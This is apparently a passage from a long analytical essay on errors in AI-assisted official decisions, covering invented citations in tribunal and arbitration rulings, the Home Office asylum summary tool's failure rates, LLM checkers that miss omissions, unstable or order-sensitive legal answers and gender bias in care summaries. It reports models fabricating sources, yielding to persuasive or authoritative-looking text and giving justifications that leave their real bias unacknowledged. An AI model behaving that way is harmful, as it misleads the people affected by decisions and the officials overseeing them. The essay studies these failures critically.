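The case for setting the award aside was unusually strong because the invented sources were the only articles and decisions that the arbitrator relied on, and they were central to his legal analysis. The judge accepted that a decision might stand if its errors were peripheral, so a party who proves that a source is invented may still lose. If a decision cites five cases for a well-known rule and one is fictitious, the other four may be enough to uphold the decision.

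Deloitte defended its Australian report in a similar way. It removed the invented references and said that the changes did not affect the report's findings or recommendations. That may be true, but it would mean that the conclusions were not based on those references, and the reader still doesn't know what they were based on.

The Quebec judge also held that the arbitrator had failed to decide the dispute himself, because he had left significant parts of the award to generative AI. The parties had appointed him and were entitled to his own decision, though he could get help with drafting, as judges do from clerks and colleagues.

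### What the courts found about AI, and what others suspect

The Quebec case is the only one of the three in which a court found that AI had written part of a decision. That finding mattered legally because the court objected to the arbitrator handing over his task. A challenge to a false statement usually doesn't depend on such a finding. The refusal based on the Moroccan note would have been just as unsound if an official had invented the note without any software.

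The Upper Tribunal judge was more cautious than some headlines. He wrote that the references to the missing note "bear hallmarks consistent with the use of artificial intelligence", and that if AI had invented the document, this was "an extremely serious failing". He was firmer about the consequence, comparing reliance on a document that had never existed with reliance on bogus evidence. The Home Office did not address his remarks about AI, and the woman's appeal was still going on when the press reported the ruling.

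All asylum decision-makers have had the Home Office's policy search tool since July 2025. It is a chat-style program that writes answers to caseworkers' questions about country policy, and Open Rights Group found that the department has no quality check on the text it generates. A tool of this kind could produce the error in the Moroccan refusal, but Open Rights Group does not connect the two, so for now the link is a guess.

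No court has ruled in Adé's case. The department disclosed that it had used generative AI in reviewing her application, but it insists that a human officer made the decision. Her lawyer inferred that the software had invented the duties. A summary that a reader submitted to Slashdot presents this inference as fact, and Peoples Gazette (2026), a Nigerian news site, attributes the false duties to the AI review without qualification. The same article calls Adé Nigerian, while Powell describes her as French. Adé is the person best placed to say whether either description is wrong, which illustrates why false personal facts are at the top of the table.

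Lee, who keeps a count of British decisions that involve invented material, warns that the use of AI is suspected but unconfirmed in some of them. An invented citation with a perfectly formed title is a good reason to suspect a language model, but people also misremember titles, merge two documents into one and copy references they have never opened.

Courts normally protect the privacy of a decision-maker's deliberations. Under the judge's approach in the Quebec ruling, as Administrative Law Matters explains it, an affected party who finds invented sources or other signs of AI in a decision may have grounds for getting that protection lifted. The decision-maker may then have to explain how he used the software and hand over his prompts, so that the court can judge whether he made the decision himself.

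A checkable error can lead a party to hidden ones. Someone who proves that a citation is false may learn that the arbitrator never read her submissions, which she could not have discovered from the award. This requires the draft to contain at least one visible mistake, and citation-checking software removes the most obvious ones. If every sentence in the decision is true and every source is real, the party has no such grounds for asking what the decision-maker read and what he left out.

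## Omitted facts and omitted options

A decision can omit the fact that would have changed it even if every sentence in it is true. A reader who doubts a sentence can test it, as Adé tested the duties in her letter. But the text doesn't show where something was left out, so to notice an omission, a reader has to know what the decision should contain and check the text against that.

The list also has to be selective. An asylum interview transcript can run to 50 pages or more, so a usable summary has to leave out most of what the claimant said. An omission is an error only if the missing material was relevant to the decision. To detect such an error, the reader has to know what is in the file and which parts are relevant to the rule the official applied.

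A claimant can notice that evidence was left out if the decision letter is specific, for example if it says she sent no medical evidence when she remembers sending three reports. If the letter says only that the official is not satisfied that her condition is severe, she has nothing to refute.

### Missing facts and missing options

Suppose a woman tells her asylum interviewer that police came to her brother's house looking for her a month after she fled. The summary of her interview leaves this out, and the official refuses her claim because the authorities seem to have lost interest in her. She can't tell from the refusal letter whether he didn't believe the visit happened, thought it unimportant or never read about it. If someone showed her the summary, she would probably notice the omission quickly, because she supplied the fact and knows how much it matters to her claim.

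Suppose a benefit claimant misses an appointment, and the department stops her payments for 13 weeks. The rules (invented for this example) also allow a warning for a first lapse, but the draft doesn't mention that option. She could read the letter, the summary and the whole file without noticing the omission, because it doesn't concern anything that happened to her. She would have to know the rule to notice it.

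| What the draft leaves out | Would the summary show her the gap? | What she needs |
|---|---|---|
| Her own account of a police visit | Probably | The summary |
| A social worker's report in her favour | Only if she knew about the report | The case file |
| A warning in place of a sanction | No | The law, or an adviser who knows it |

A missed exemption can be even harder to spot. If the rules exempt people who care for a disabled relative, and the claimant never mentioned caring for her mother because nobody asked, the relevant fact isn't in the file either. Even a perfect summary of the file would lead to the wrong decision. The institution doesn't know she is a carer, and she has no reason to tell it because she doesn't know about the exemption.

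Officials also omit options when no software is involved. Duncan Lewis Solicitors' *Home Office To Reconsider Asylum And Trafficking Decisions Following Judicial Review Challenge* (2026) describes an Albanian man who had no lawyer when the Home Office decided in December 2023 that he was not a victim of trafficking. In September 2025 his new solicitors asked it to reconsider and sent reports from trafficking, psychiatric and country experts. The Home Office refused to consider the request because it came after a 30-day deadline that the original decision had not mentioned.

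The department was following interim instructions that took effect in July 2025, but it did not publish them until April 2026. During those nine months, even a lawyer who thought to look for a deadline could not have found it. After the man went to court, the department agreed to reconsider both the trafficking decision and his asylum claim. The account comes from his solicitors and doesn't mention AI, but a drafting tool that works from old letters could easily repeat such an omission in every new one.

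### The Home Office's interview summaries

The best-documented case of AI summaries in official decisions is the Home Office's Asylum Case Summarisation tool. It uses a language model to write short summaries of asylum interview transcripts for the officials who will decide the claims. Open Rights Group identifies the model as GPT-4o, a 2024 model.

The Home Office tried the tool in two eight-week pilots in 2024, with 60 decision-makers in the first and 45 in the second. According to its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025), technical specialists read every summary before a decision-maker could use it. They removed the 9 per cent that were inaccurate or had missing information, and officials handled those cases in the usual way. The evaluation gives no separate rate for omissions.

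Of the 26 decision-makers who answered a survey after the first pilot, 77 per cent said the summary helped them understand the case quickly, but only 42 per cent said it gave them the right amount of information. Six (23 per cent) were not fully confident in the summaries, although the specialists had already removed those they considered faulty.

The department's strongest evidence that the tool is safe also comes from the pilot. Reviewers checked a sample of decisions made with and without the tool, found a similar share of sound decisions in both groups, and did not attribute any unsound decisions to the tool. But the pilot tested the tool together with a full manual check of its output, so it provides little evidence about what happens when faulty summaries reach officials, as they normally would without that check.

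### The 203 summaries

The tool went into general use on 27 April 2026. Between then and July, specialists in the department checked 203 of its summaries. *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* (Illingworth, 2026), which is based partly on the department's answers to freedom of information requests, reports that 139 passed and 45 failed. Those figures don't account for the other 19.

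The failure rate is 45 ÷ 203, or 22.2 per cent. If the specialists chose the 203 at random, the uncertainty from sampling is:

- standard error: √(0.222 × 0.778 ÷ 203) = 0.029
- 95 per cent interval: 0.222 ± 1.96 × 0.029, or about 16 to 28 per cent

If all 19 unexplained summaries had failed, the rate would be 32 per cent. Summaries that fail, or that a specialist flags, go to a second review, and 30 of the 56 that reached it failed again. Counting only those 30 gives a rate of 15 per cent, with an interval of about 10 to 20. EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, a report by an immigration law network, quotes the campaigners as saying that both 22 and 15 per cent are "significantly higher" than the pilot's 9 per cent. This is clearly true of the 22 per cent, but the 15 per cent is only just outside the range that chance could explain. The two checks also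 applied different standards and used different reviewers, and those differences alone can change an error rate.

It is unclear whether the sample was random. Open Rights Group calls the exercise "dip sampling", a term for spot checks however the items are picked, and neither EIN nor Illingworth explains how the specialists chose the 203 summaries. The 22 per cent figure is too high for the tool as a whole if they looked mainly at summaries that had already worried somebody, and too low if they started with short, simple interviews. The interval doesn't account for bias in either direction.

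The standard for failure matters even more for omissions. Illingworth reports that only two of the marking form's five criteria can fail a summary: a low score for factual consistency, or a judgement that the summary is not useful for getting to know the case. Specialists also score relevance, which covers whether the summary left out the most important facts from the interview, but a low relevance score doesn't fail the summary. A specialist may well call a summary with an enormous gap useless, so some of the 45 may be omissions. But an accurate summary that gave a good outline of the woman's claim could leave out the police visit and still pass.

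Open Rights Group also says that the department checked just 0.3 per cent of summaries. The department has not disclosed how many summaries the tool produced, so this figure depends on an estimate of about 70,000 cases, based on four months at an average of 17,515 a month. The tool was in general use for only a little over three of those months, so the share may be nearer 0.4 per cent.

A random sample of 203 estimates the error rate almost as precisely for 70,000 summaries as for 7,000, but checking such a small share is unlikely to catch the error in any one person's summary. At a failure rate of 22 per cent, the tool would have produced more than 10,000 faulty summaries in the period, of which this check found 45. Caseworkers, who use the summaries every day, can also report bad ones to a dedicated inbox. According to Illingworth, it received seven reports in four months, far fewer than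 the number of faults a small team found by looking for them.

### Whether officials read the transcript

Claimants can't be expected to catch these omissions. Illingworth reports that Anna Turley, the minister responsible, confirmed in August 2026 that the department does not specifically tell claimants when it has used AI on their claims. Adé's letter at least had a disclaimer. An asylum seeker can correct the record of her interview but doesn't see the summary of it. If she doesn't know the summary exists, she has no reason to ask what it left out.

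The Home Office replies that a gap in the summary shouldn't affect the decision. Turley's predecessor, Alex Norris, told Parliament in *Asylum* (2026) that decision-makers must read all the evidence and case notes before deciding a claim, and that regular quality checks cover whether they considered every document. He had said in an earlier answer that a government evaluation taskforce had reviewed and agreed the pilot's methods. According to Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026), a spokesperson told WIRED that the tools only help caseworkers navigate interview records and policy information, and that the department monitors their performance and will publish updated evaluations.

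Open Rights Group, which campaigns for a ban on AI in immigration decisions, wants the department to suspend both of its asylum tools and commission an independent audit. It argues that the tools can filter, reframe or omit relevant facts, and that the department released them without proper testing or training. The group's aims are a reason to treat its descriptions of the tools with caution, but the counts come from ministers' letters and official disclosures.

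Both sides agree that a summary must not replace the file, but they dispute whether officials follow that rule. The Labour MP Tony Vaughan, a critic of the rollout, said that AI "can never be a substitute for reading all the documents", according to Computing's *Home Office AI tool for asylum decisions under fire*, and the department has the same rule. If officials follow it, they have something to compare the summary against, which the claimant lacks, and an omission from the summary does limited harm.

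The main evidence on this is the time saved. In the pilot, people with the tool took 23 minutes (32 per cent) less to review transcripts than people without it, which implies a drop from about 72 minutes to 49. Illingworth argues that the tool saves time only to the extent that the summary replaces the record. That goes slightly too far, because users said the summary worked as a refresher, and someone who already knows the outline of a story can read it faster without skipping anything. But such a reader may also skim the pages the outline doesn't cover, which is where an omitted fact would be. The pilot relied on decision-makers' own reports, so it can't show which happened.

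The summaries in the pilot also gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the tool simple. References mainly help a reader check what a summary contains, but they would also help a reader find gaps. An official could at least see that no sentence cited pages 28 to 40, and read those pages first.

The department's policy search tool may also omit information. It summarises country notes that are themselves summaries, and Open Rights Group warns that people with unusual claims may lose out when a tool relies on such narrow sources. EIN reports that the department had stopped testing this tool by August. The department is also developing an assistant to help caseworkers write decision letters, according to a ministerial answer in Parallel Parliament's *Asylum*. If the assistant worked from the interview summary, anything missing from the summary would also be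 missing from the reasons in the letter.

Better evidence may come from outside the department. Bot Mutiny says that the borders inspector, while choosing next year's inspections, has asked Open Rights Group for more information, though the inspector would not confirm any topic. It also says that OpenAI will retire GPT-4 in January, so the department will presumably have to switch the tool to a newer model and measure its errors again.

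### Asking a second model to find the gap

Reading every transcript by hand would take up most of the time the software saves, so an institution may prefer to have another language model check each summary against its source. British immigration judges already have a similar tool. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports that they may use a restricted version of Microsoft's Copilot to comment on how fully a decision deals with the evidence and submissions, and to identify omissions. If the tool compares the decision with a summary of the evidence, it can't find anything the summary left out.

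Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, measured how well such checks work in medicine, where AI "scribes" turn a conversation between doctor and patient into a clinical note. As in the Home Office's task, a model condenses a long transcript into a short official document. In three published audits of these scribes, omissions made up between 54 and 86 per cent of all errors.

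To test a checking model, the researchers needed notes with known gaps. They had models extract a list of facts from each transcript, audit the list, and repair the clinical note so that it covered the facts. Then they introduced a single error, which produced 500 pairs of notes, each with one correct and one flawed version. In 298 pairs the flawed version lacked a fact, and in 202 it contained an added or altered one.

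Even deliberate omissions were difficult to make. About a third of the facts appeared in more than one place in a note, and only 71 of 126 attempts to completely remove a fact passed the researchers' checks. Many real omissions are also partial. A note may omit a finding from the examination section but mention it in the conclusion, so the reader thinks the subject is covered.

The researchers tried eight versions of the check. In some, they told the model to look only for unsupported statements, and in others they told it to look for missing information as well. The model gave either a yes-or-no answer or a score out of ten, either once or eight times. The main measure was how often the model rated the flawed note below the correct version of the same note, with ties counting as half, so random guessing would score 0.5.

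| What the model had to do | Added or altered content | Omissions |
|---|---|---|
| Look for unsupported statements; answer yes or no, once | 0.875 | 0.500 |
| Look for missing information too; answer yes or no, once | 0.792 | 0.539 |
| Look for missing information too; score out of ten, eight times | 0.939 | 0.634 |

The eight versions scored 0.79 to 0.94 on added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 on omissions. The best version scored somewhat higher when the omitted fact was missing from the note entirely (0.69) than when it was fully restated elsewhere in the note (0.53).

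These figures overstate how well the checks would work in practice, because an institution never has a correct version of the same note to compare with. Given one note at a time, the version with the best omission score flagged 8.3 per cent of notes with an omission and 6.5 per cent of perfect notes, a difference that chance could explain. Asking a direct yes-or-no question about whether anything was missing raised these rates to about 40 and 32 per cent. The model flagged more notes of both kinds but did not get noticeably better at telling which ones had omissions.

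Fox and colleagues give an explanation that would also fit the affected party's difficulty, which is that a model can check a false statement against the transcript but an omission gives it nothing to look up. They also cite AbsenceBench, a 2025 test by Fu and colleagues in which models saw an original document and an edited one side by side. The models scored 86 to 99.5 per cent at finding insertions, on a measure that combines missed changes and false alarms, but their scores fell by 57 per cent on average for deletions. Fu and colleagues suggest that this is because a model processes text by attending to the words in front of it, and a deletion leaves no words to attend to. Marking where text had been removed helped, but a checker outside a test doesn't know where to put the marks.

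The size of the problem depends on the model. In the main experiment, all the checks used one model in OpenAI's GPT family, which answered without reasoning first. A Google Gemini model that did reason showed the same gap between the two kinds of error, but one of its checks flagged around 20 per cent of the notes with omissions and under 4 per cent of the good ones.

### Listing the facts first

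Fox and colleagues got better results by having the model first list the facts in the transcript, then check the note for each one. This replaces the open question "Is anything missing?" with a series of questions about specific facts, such as "Does the note record that the patient is allergic to penicillin?"

Take an invented insurance claim. The policy covers sudden leaks but not gradual ones, and the AI-written summary reads:

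> The policyholder returned on 3 March after 12 days away and found the kitchen floor under water. She reported it the next day. A plumber replaced a failed pipe joint. Photographs show a stain on the skirting board. She claims £4,200.

Every sentence in the summary is true. The claims handler sees the stain, concludes that the pipe had been leaking for weeks, and refuses the claim. A checker using the list-then-verify method first lists the facts in the file without consulting the summary. It then looks for each fact in the summary and marks how much that fact matters to whether the leak was sudden.

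| Fact in the file | Source | In the summary? | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She was away for 12 days | Claim form | Yes | Some |
| A pipe joint failed | Plumber's report | Yes | Some |
| The break was clean, with no corrosion | Plumber's report | No | High |
| A neighbour saw a dry floor on 1 March | Neighbour's email | No | High |
| The skirting board is stained | Photographs | Yes | Some |
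| The stain was there when she bought the house | Claim form | No | High |
| The plumber arrived at 9.40 | Plumber's report | No | None |

The check finds four missing facts, three of which count against the refusal. Without the last column, the handler would also have to look into the time of the plumber's visit. A partial omission can mislead. Because the summary mentions the failed joint from the plumber's report, a handler could easily assume that it covers everything important in the report.

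In the experiment, one version of this method ran as a series of separate steps. It flagged 24.6 per cent of the notes with an omission and 2.7 per cent of the perfect ones. Another version put the whole procedure into a single prompt and let the model reason first. It flagged 36.9 per cent of the notes with an omission and 6.2 per cent of the perfect ones. The second version was better at detecting omissions, but it still missed more than six in ten. Both versions failed when the omitted fact was restated elsewhere in the note.

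For an institution, the value of a flag also depends on how many summaries have gaps. Suppose 1,000 out of 10,000 summaries leave out something important, and the single prompt performs as it did in the experiment. It would flag 369 of those and 558 good ones, so about 40 per cent of its flags would be correct. An official could check the flags quickly, since each flag based on a list of facts can show which fact is missing. The other 631 faulty summaries would go through unflagged, and an official who relied on the check might read them less carefully.

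Fox works for Composo, an AI evaluation company with an interest in showing that ordinary checks fail and that a better method exists. The results don't look like advertising, though, because Composo's own production checker scored 0.518 on omissions, barely better than chance. A greater concern is that most of the validation was internal. A physician who didn't know which method was which sided with the step-by-step method on all ten notes where it disagreed with the best ordinary check, but that physician was also one of the paper's authors. The methods needed recalibration on real notes from commercial scribes, so these exact rates are unlikely to hold in an asylum or insurance office.

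The method as tested also finds only missing facts. Listing what is in the claim file would not reveal that the policy has separate cover for accidental damage, or that the policyholder can ask for an independent assessor. To catch omitted options like these, the checker needs a second list, drawn from the rules, of the options an official should consider. This list may be easier to make than the list of facts, because the options are much the same for everyone who applies under the same rule. An institution could write it once and use it for thousands of decisions. Fox and colleagues did not test such a list, and it would still miss an exemption that depends on something nobody asked the claimant.

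### What people notice

People may not share the models' particular weakness with omissions, but they do miss many errors. In a 2025 experiment by Biro and colleagues, 20 primary care doctors reviewed AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages. Four of the drafts contained errors. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that the doctors missed two thirds of the faulty drafts on average, and that only one doctor addressed all four. 90 per cent of the doctors agreed that the drafts were trustworthy.

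According to Fox and colleagues, the doctors caught omissions and objective errors at about the same rate, between a quarter and a third of each. This suggests that models may have more trouble with omissions than human reviewers do, but the evidence is thin. Twenty doctors each reviewed four faulty drafts, which gave them 80 chances to catch an error, and they caught about 27. With so few catches across two types of error, the study could easily have missed a moderate difference between the rates.

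The doctors also had an advantage that most affected parties lack. A doctor reading a reply about a new medicine knows from training that it should mention side effects, so she can notice if they are missing. A refused applicant knows which facts of her own story should appear in the decision, but she usually doesn't know which rules should.

Neither study tested affected parties. The survey of American patients reading their doctors' notes comes closer, but it could count only the mistakes that patients reported, not the omissions they missed. A direct test would be simple to design. Researchers could show claimants summaries of their own interviews, half of them missing one important fact, and count how many people notice. They could do the same with decision letters that leave out an available option. The claimants would probably do better than the doctors on the interviews and much worse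 on the options, but this is a guess.

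## Evidence given the wrong weight

A decision can state every relevant fact correctly and still be wrong because the official gave one of them too much or too little weight. Looking up the sources won't reveal this error. Listing the facts in the file and checking the draft for each one, as Fox and colleagues did, won't reveal it either, because nothing is missing.

### One claim, two drafts

In an invented example, a benefit is for people who can't walk 50 metres on most days. The claimant has rheumatoid arthritis. Her consultant, who has treated her for six years, reports that she can walk 30 to 40 metres on five days a week and further on the other two. An assessor met her once and saw her walk 60 metres without stopping. The claimant wrote that she gave up work in March, but her employer's letter gives the month as May.

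A language model could write two drafts from this file that both begin:

> The consultant reports that the claimant can walk 30 to 40 metres on five days a week. The assessor saw her walk 60 metres without stopping. The claimant said she stopped work in March, but her employer said May.

The first draft continues:

> This discrepancy casts doubt on the claimant's account of her condition, on which the consultant partly relied. I prefer the assessor's direct observation and refuse the claim.

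The second continues:

> The assessor saw her on one day, but the consultant has followed her condition for six years. The discrepancy is not about her mobility. I prefer the consultant's report and award the benefit.

If the claimant receives the first letter, she can check all the facts in it and find them correct. She may think the wrong month shouldn't have mattered, but the officer can reply, "I considered all the evidence."

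Putting numbers on the evidence shows what went wrong. The weight of a piece of evidence can be expressed as a likelihood ratio, which is how probable the evidence is if the claimant qualifies, divided by how probable it is if she doesn't. Suppose the officer starts with even odds:

- The consultant's report is eight times as likely if she qualifies, so its ratio is 8.
- If she qualifies and has two good days a week, the assessor had a 2 in 7 chance (0.29) of seeing her on one. Someone who can usually walk 50 metres would manage it on about 95 per cent of visits. The ratio is 0.29 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.3.
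- Of people with good claims, 20 per cent get a month wrong, compared with 25 per cent of people with bad ones. The ratio is 0.8.

The odds that she qualifies are 8 × 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.92, a probability of 66 per cent. A refusal would probably be correct only if the ratio for the wrong month were below about 0.42. A ratio of 0.2, for example, would lower the probability that she qualifies to 32 per cent, but it would mean that people with bad claims get months wrong five times as often as people with good ones.

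Officials don't make calculations like this one, which uses invented figures and treats the three pieces of evidence as independent. But the first draft relies on a similar assumption about what a wrong month proves. The draft never states that assumption, so the claimant can't refute it.

### What would prove the error

The claimant could prove her case easily if she could quote a standard for weight, such as department guidance telling officials to ignore discrepancies unrelated to her condition. Often there is no such standard. Suttle and Lillis (2026) note in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* that the law often doesn't fully determine an answer, and that institutions appoint decision-makers to use their own judgement in such cases.

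A second decision on the same file would also help. If another officer awarded the benefit, the claimant would know that the evidence didn't force a refusal, though not which officer was right. The second decision has to be independent of the first, so an official can't get one by asking a language model to look again in the same chat session, where its earlier answer can affect the new one. Suttle and Lillis had models decide a case and then gave them an argument for the other side. Claude Sonnet 4.5 switched sides in 11 to 18 per cent of trials, depending on its settings, when the conversation left out its earlier answer, and in 55 to 66 per cent when the conversation included it. GPT-5.1 switched less often when its earlier answer was included, in 6 to 11 per cent of trials rather than 17 to 19 per cent.

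Without a standard or a second decision to compare with, the claimant needs many similar cases to detect that evidence was given the wrong weight. Suppose a department refuses 50 of every 100 claims that contain a small date error, and 40 of every 100 comparable claims without one. About ten of the 50 refusals are due to the date errors, but nobody can tell from the letters which ten. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this gap at the usual significance level, someone would need nearly 400 claims of each kind, far more than the few dozen an adviser might know.

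Researchers can make these missing comparisons much more easily, because they can give a model the same file repeatedly, changing one thing at a time.

### The same question twenty times

Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, took 500 US federal appeal cases in which one judge had dissented. They had a model condense each case into three paragraphs of facts and one of argument for each side, with the names changed. They then put each question to three models 20 times in identical words, with the models' "temperature", which controls how random their word choice is, set to zero.

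Blair-Stanek and Van Durme called a model unstable on a question if its 20 answers didn't all favour the same party. Claude 3.5 was unstable on 10.6 per cent of the questions, GPT-4o on 43.0 per cent and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4 per cent. OpenAI's o1, which reasons at length before answering and doesn't allow a temperature of zero, was unstable on 14 of the 50 questions they tried it on. The models are proprietary, so they could only guess at the causes. One possibility is that servers add up long lists of numbers in different orders and round them slightly differently.

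These percentages overstate how often two people with identical files would get different results, because a single differing answer out of 20 counts as instability. Two runs will disagree 42 per cent of the time (2 × 0.7 × 0.3) if a model's answers split 14 to 6, but less than 10 per cent of the time if they split 19 to 1.

A legal expert compared pairs of answers in which the same model had reached opposite conclusions, and found no unsound analysis in any. The runs "simply weighed arguments or interests differently", as the two disability drafts do. A party who received one of these answers would have found a competent argument for the result and no sign that another run had reached the opposite one.

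These were hard cases by design, and the models date from 2024. Suttle and Lillis later tested 20 model set-ups on 15 split decisions from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. When given only the facts and the legal question, the models gave their most common answer in 71 to 97 per cent of runs. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the most consistent, but its answer still sometimes changed between runs.

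Chance probably affects easy cases much less than close ones. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) describes a model that marks answers against a list of criteria and gives a probability that each criterion is met. About 3 per cent of its verdicts on one set of answers changed across five runs, and each time the average probability was between 40 and 60 per cent. If casework models behave the same way, chance will mainly decide close claims, where a reviewer is least likely to call either result wrong.

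No comparable figures exist for the Home Office's asylum summaries. The department has refused to publish its prompt (the instructions it gives the model), and Open Rights Group warns that small changes in a prompt can alter the output considerably. Illingworth set out to reconstruct the prompt, sit the asylum interview himself and generate the summary a hundred times to see how it varied. The department could run a similar test, but a reconstructed prompt can't show how stable the real summaries are.

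### Changing the order

The order in which evidence appears shouldn't affect the result. When Suttle and Lillis reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, the winner changed in 11 per cent of trials for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 14 to 17 per cent for GPT-5.1, and 16 to 18 per cent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. For the smallest GPT-5 model, with minimal reasoning, the winner changed in 58 per cent of trials, roughly what choosing the winner at random would produce.

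Some of these changes would have happened without any reordering. In the models' more thorough settings, Gemini gave its usual answer 92 per cent of the time and Claude 97 per cent. This implies that two identical runs would disagree in 8 to 15 per cent of cases for Gemini and 3 to 6 per cent for Claude. Gemini's 11 per cent change rate could therefore be ordinary variation between runs, but order probably explains most of Claude's 18 per cent. The comparison is rough because the repeated runs didn't include the parties' arguments.

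Liu, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Legal Fact Prediction*, found a larger effect in Chinese civil cases. They collected 657 cases. Where both sides had submitted evidence, they had models predict the outcome with one side's evidence first, then again with the other side's first.

| Predicted to lose every claim | Plaintiff's evidence last | Defendant's evidence last |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 | 1.8% of plaintiffs | 18.4% of plaintiffs |
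| GPT-4o | 29.8% of plaintiffs | 28.8% of plaintiffs |

In the actual judgments, 17.2 per cent of these plaintiffs lost every claim. When the defendant's evidence came last, Claude predicted a similar percentage, but it got only about half of the individual judgments right. An institution that only compared its overall refusal rate with last year's would miss these errors.

As plaintiffs' lead in the number of items of evidence grew, the models also generally predicted too many complete victories for them. By the same pattern, the woman with arthritis might do better with three short letters from her consultant than with one full report.

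Order effects have no simple correction because their direction varies. Both versions of Claude Haiku 4.5 that Suttle and Lillis tested favoured whichever party came second, while DeepSeek's reasoning model favoured the first. In *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?* (2026), language models playing jurors in criminal trials tended to stick to their early impressions.

Presentation can also affect how much weight evidence gets. Suttle and Lillis had four models write arguments for both sides of each case. The better writers won about 58 to 70 per cent of the time, depending on which model judged, even though they argued each side equally often. Giving the writers a summary of the arguments from the real case narrowed the gap only slightly. A claimant's own statement may therefore get less weight than a professionally written report.

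Molfetta, Cocchieri and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophants in the Courtroom*, found that models answering legal questions relied too readily on authoritative-looking passages, even when the researchers had altered the passages to mislead. Larger models did this more, and the models were also affected by superficial formatting. An assessor's report could likewise gain weight from its official template, though the researchers didn't test benefit claims.

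If a drafting tool retrieves past cases for comparison, other people's files can change the result. In *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions* (2026), the outcomes of the retrieved cases pushed a model's decision on a borderline case one way, and their facts pushed it the other way. To check whether this had happened, a claimant would need to know which cases the tool had retrieved, as well as what was in her own file.

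### Changing only the person's gender

Instability and order effects affect individuals by chance, but a model can also be consistently biased against a group. Rickman (2025), in *Evaluating gender bias in large language models in long-term care*, tested for such bias in the kind of summary a care manager might read before deciding how urgently someone needs help. He took 617 descriptions of older people's needs from a London local authority's records and made a second version of each, changing only the person's gender. He excluded records that would not make sense after the change, such as those mentioning a mastectomy.

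Four models then summarised both versions at six maximum lengths. Two of them, Google's Gemma and Meta's Llama 3, were recent models from 2024. Rickman counted the words that referred to health:

| Words in the summaries | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, physical health | 14,391 | 15,065 |
| Gemma, mental health | 3,351 | 3,623 |
| Llama 3, physical health | 13,696 | 13,618 |
| Llama 3, mental health | 2,930 | 2,912 |

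Gemma used 4.7 per cent more physical-health words and 8.1 per cent more mental-health words for men than for women. The differences for Llama 3 were small enough to be due to chance. Gemma also described men's difficulties more directly. It used "unable" 373 times for men and 276 times for women, and 18 of its 19 uses of "disabled" were for men. One man went into hospital after a fall and had treatment for "delirium, a chest infection, and Covid 19". In the summary of the same record for a woman, these became "subsequent health complications". Invented diagnoses were extremely rare, so most of the difference came from what the model left out or toned down.

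The woman in that example could read her summary and agree with it, since she did have health complications. To see the difference, she would need the summary Gemma wrote for a man with the same record, which exists only in an experiment. Even that pair wouldn't prove much, because two summaries of the same record can differ by chance. Random differences would favour women about as often as men, so the bias shows only in the totals. Across the 3,702 summaries Gemma wrote for each gender, the gap in physical-health words is about one extra word in every five or six summaries.

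A model's stated reasons may not reveal the bias either. *The Silent Judge* (2025) tested models by asking them to choose between pairs of answers with irrelevant labels, such as a date of 1950 or 2025, and swapping the labels. The models favoured answers with the recent date. The study also measured how often their written justifications gave the label as a reason, and the paper's subtitle calls the bias "unacknowledged".

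Rickman didn't measure whether anyone would receive less care. The records were under 500 words, the models were small, and a care manager normally also meets the person. His finding of no gender bias in Llama 3 may not hold for other texts, since he cites a study that found more bias when the model summarised Wikipedia content. *Sex and gender in digital mental health*, a commentary on his results, concludes that the bias came from Gemma's training and not from the technology itself. That is plausible, but the problem extends well beyond Gemma. In *Evaluating and addressing demographic disparities in medical large language models*, a systematic review, 15 of the 16 studies that tested for gender bias reported it. The true share is probably lower, because studies that find no bias may be less likely to be published.

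### Reasonable disagreement, chance and bias

An institution can object that weight is a matter of judgement. Two careful officers may read the disability file and reach different results without either making a mistake. *Caveat Lector* (2024) likewise argues that conflicting answers from language models may all be viable when a legal question allows several approaches.

The objection applies to some disagreements, but not to a result that changes with the order of the evidence. An officer who gives more weight to treating doctors than to one-off assessments can state that preference, apply it to the next claimant and defend it on appeal. If a model's drafts favour the treating doctor in one run and the one-off assessment in the next, they reflect no consistent preference that could be defended, even if each draft reads well.

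| Type of difference | Decide the same file again | Change something irrelevant |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable disagreement | The same officer reaches the same result; another may not | No change |
| Arbitrary variation | The result may change | The result may change |
| Systematic bias | The result can stay the same every time | The result changes in one direction more often |

Running the same file through a model again can expose arbitrary variation but miss a consistent bias. A model that always gives too little weight to women's health problems, for example, would do so on every run.

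Human decision-makers also vary. Each case in Blair-Stanek and Van Durme's collection divided three judges two to one, so two of those judges picked at random would disagree two times in three. Two runs of a model on the same question have at most an even chance of disagreeing. This comparison favours the models, because the researchers chose cases on which the judges had disagreed. It also compares different judges with repeated runs of one model. A fair test would give a judge the same file twice without her recognising it. *The Judge Variable* (2025) cites earlier research in which the judges' identity helped to predict outcomes even without the details of the case. That finding is consistent with both reasonable disagreement and bias.

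In August and September 2025, before the AI summarising tool went into general use, a Home Office team re-examined 47 decisions to grant asylum and judged 37 of them "likely to be incorrect" because they rested on too little evidence. These figures come from *The UK Home Office Asylum Machine Is Moving Faster*, an opinionated newsletter quoting the borders inspector. The sample is small, and the reviewers may have been too strict, but officials working without AI summaries were evidently not a reliable standard for judging the software.

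Replacing many officials with one model can reduce variation and still leave some people worse off. In *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026), three trained examiners and 26 models marked the same 15 answers from the Thai bar exam. Where the marking rules gave no guidance, the examiners split two to one between two coherent readings. Twenty-two of the models gave marks in or near the majority's range, and none consistently followed the minority. Marking by model would be more consistent, but a candidate whose answer deserved a higher mark on the minority reading would lose the chance of being marked by an examiner who shared it.

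## Legal reasoning that reads well and is wrong

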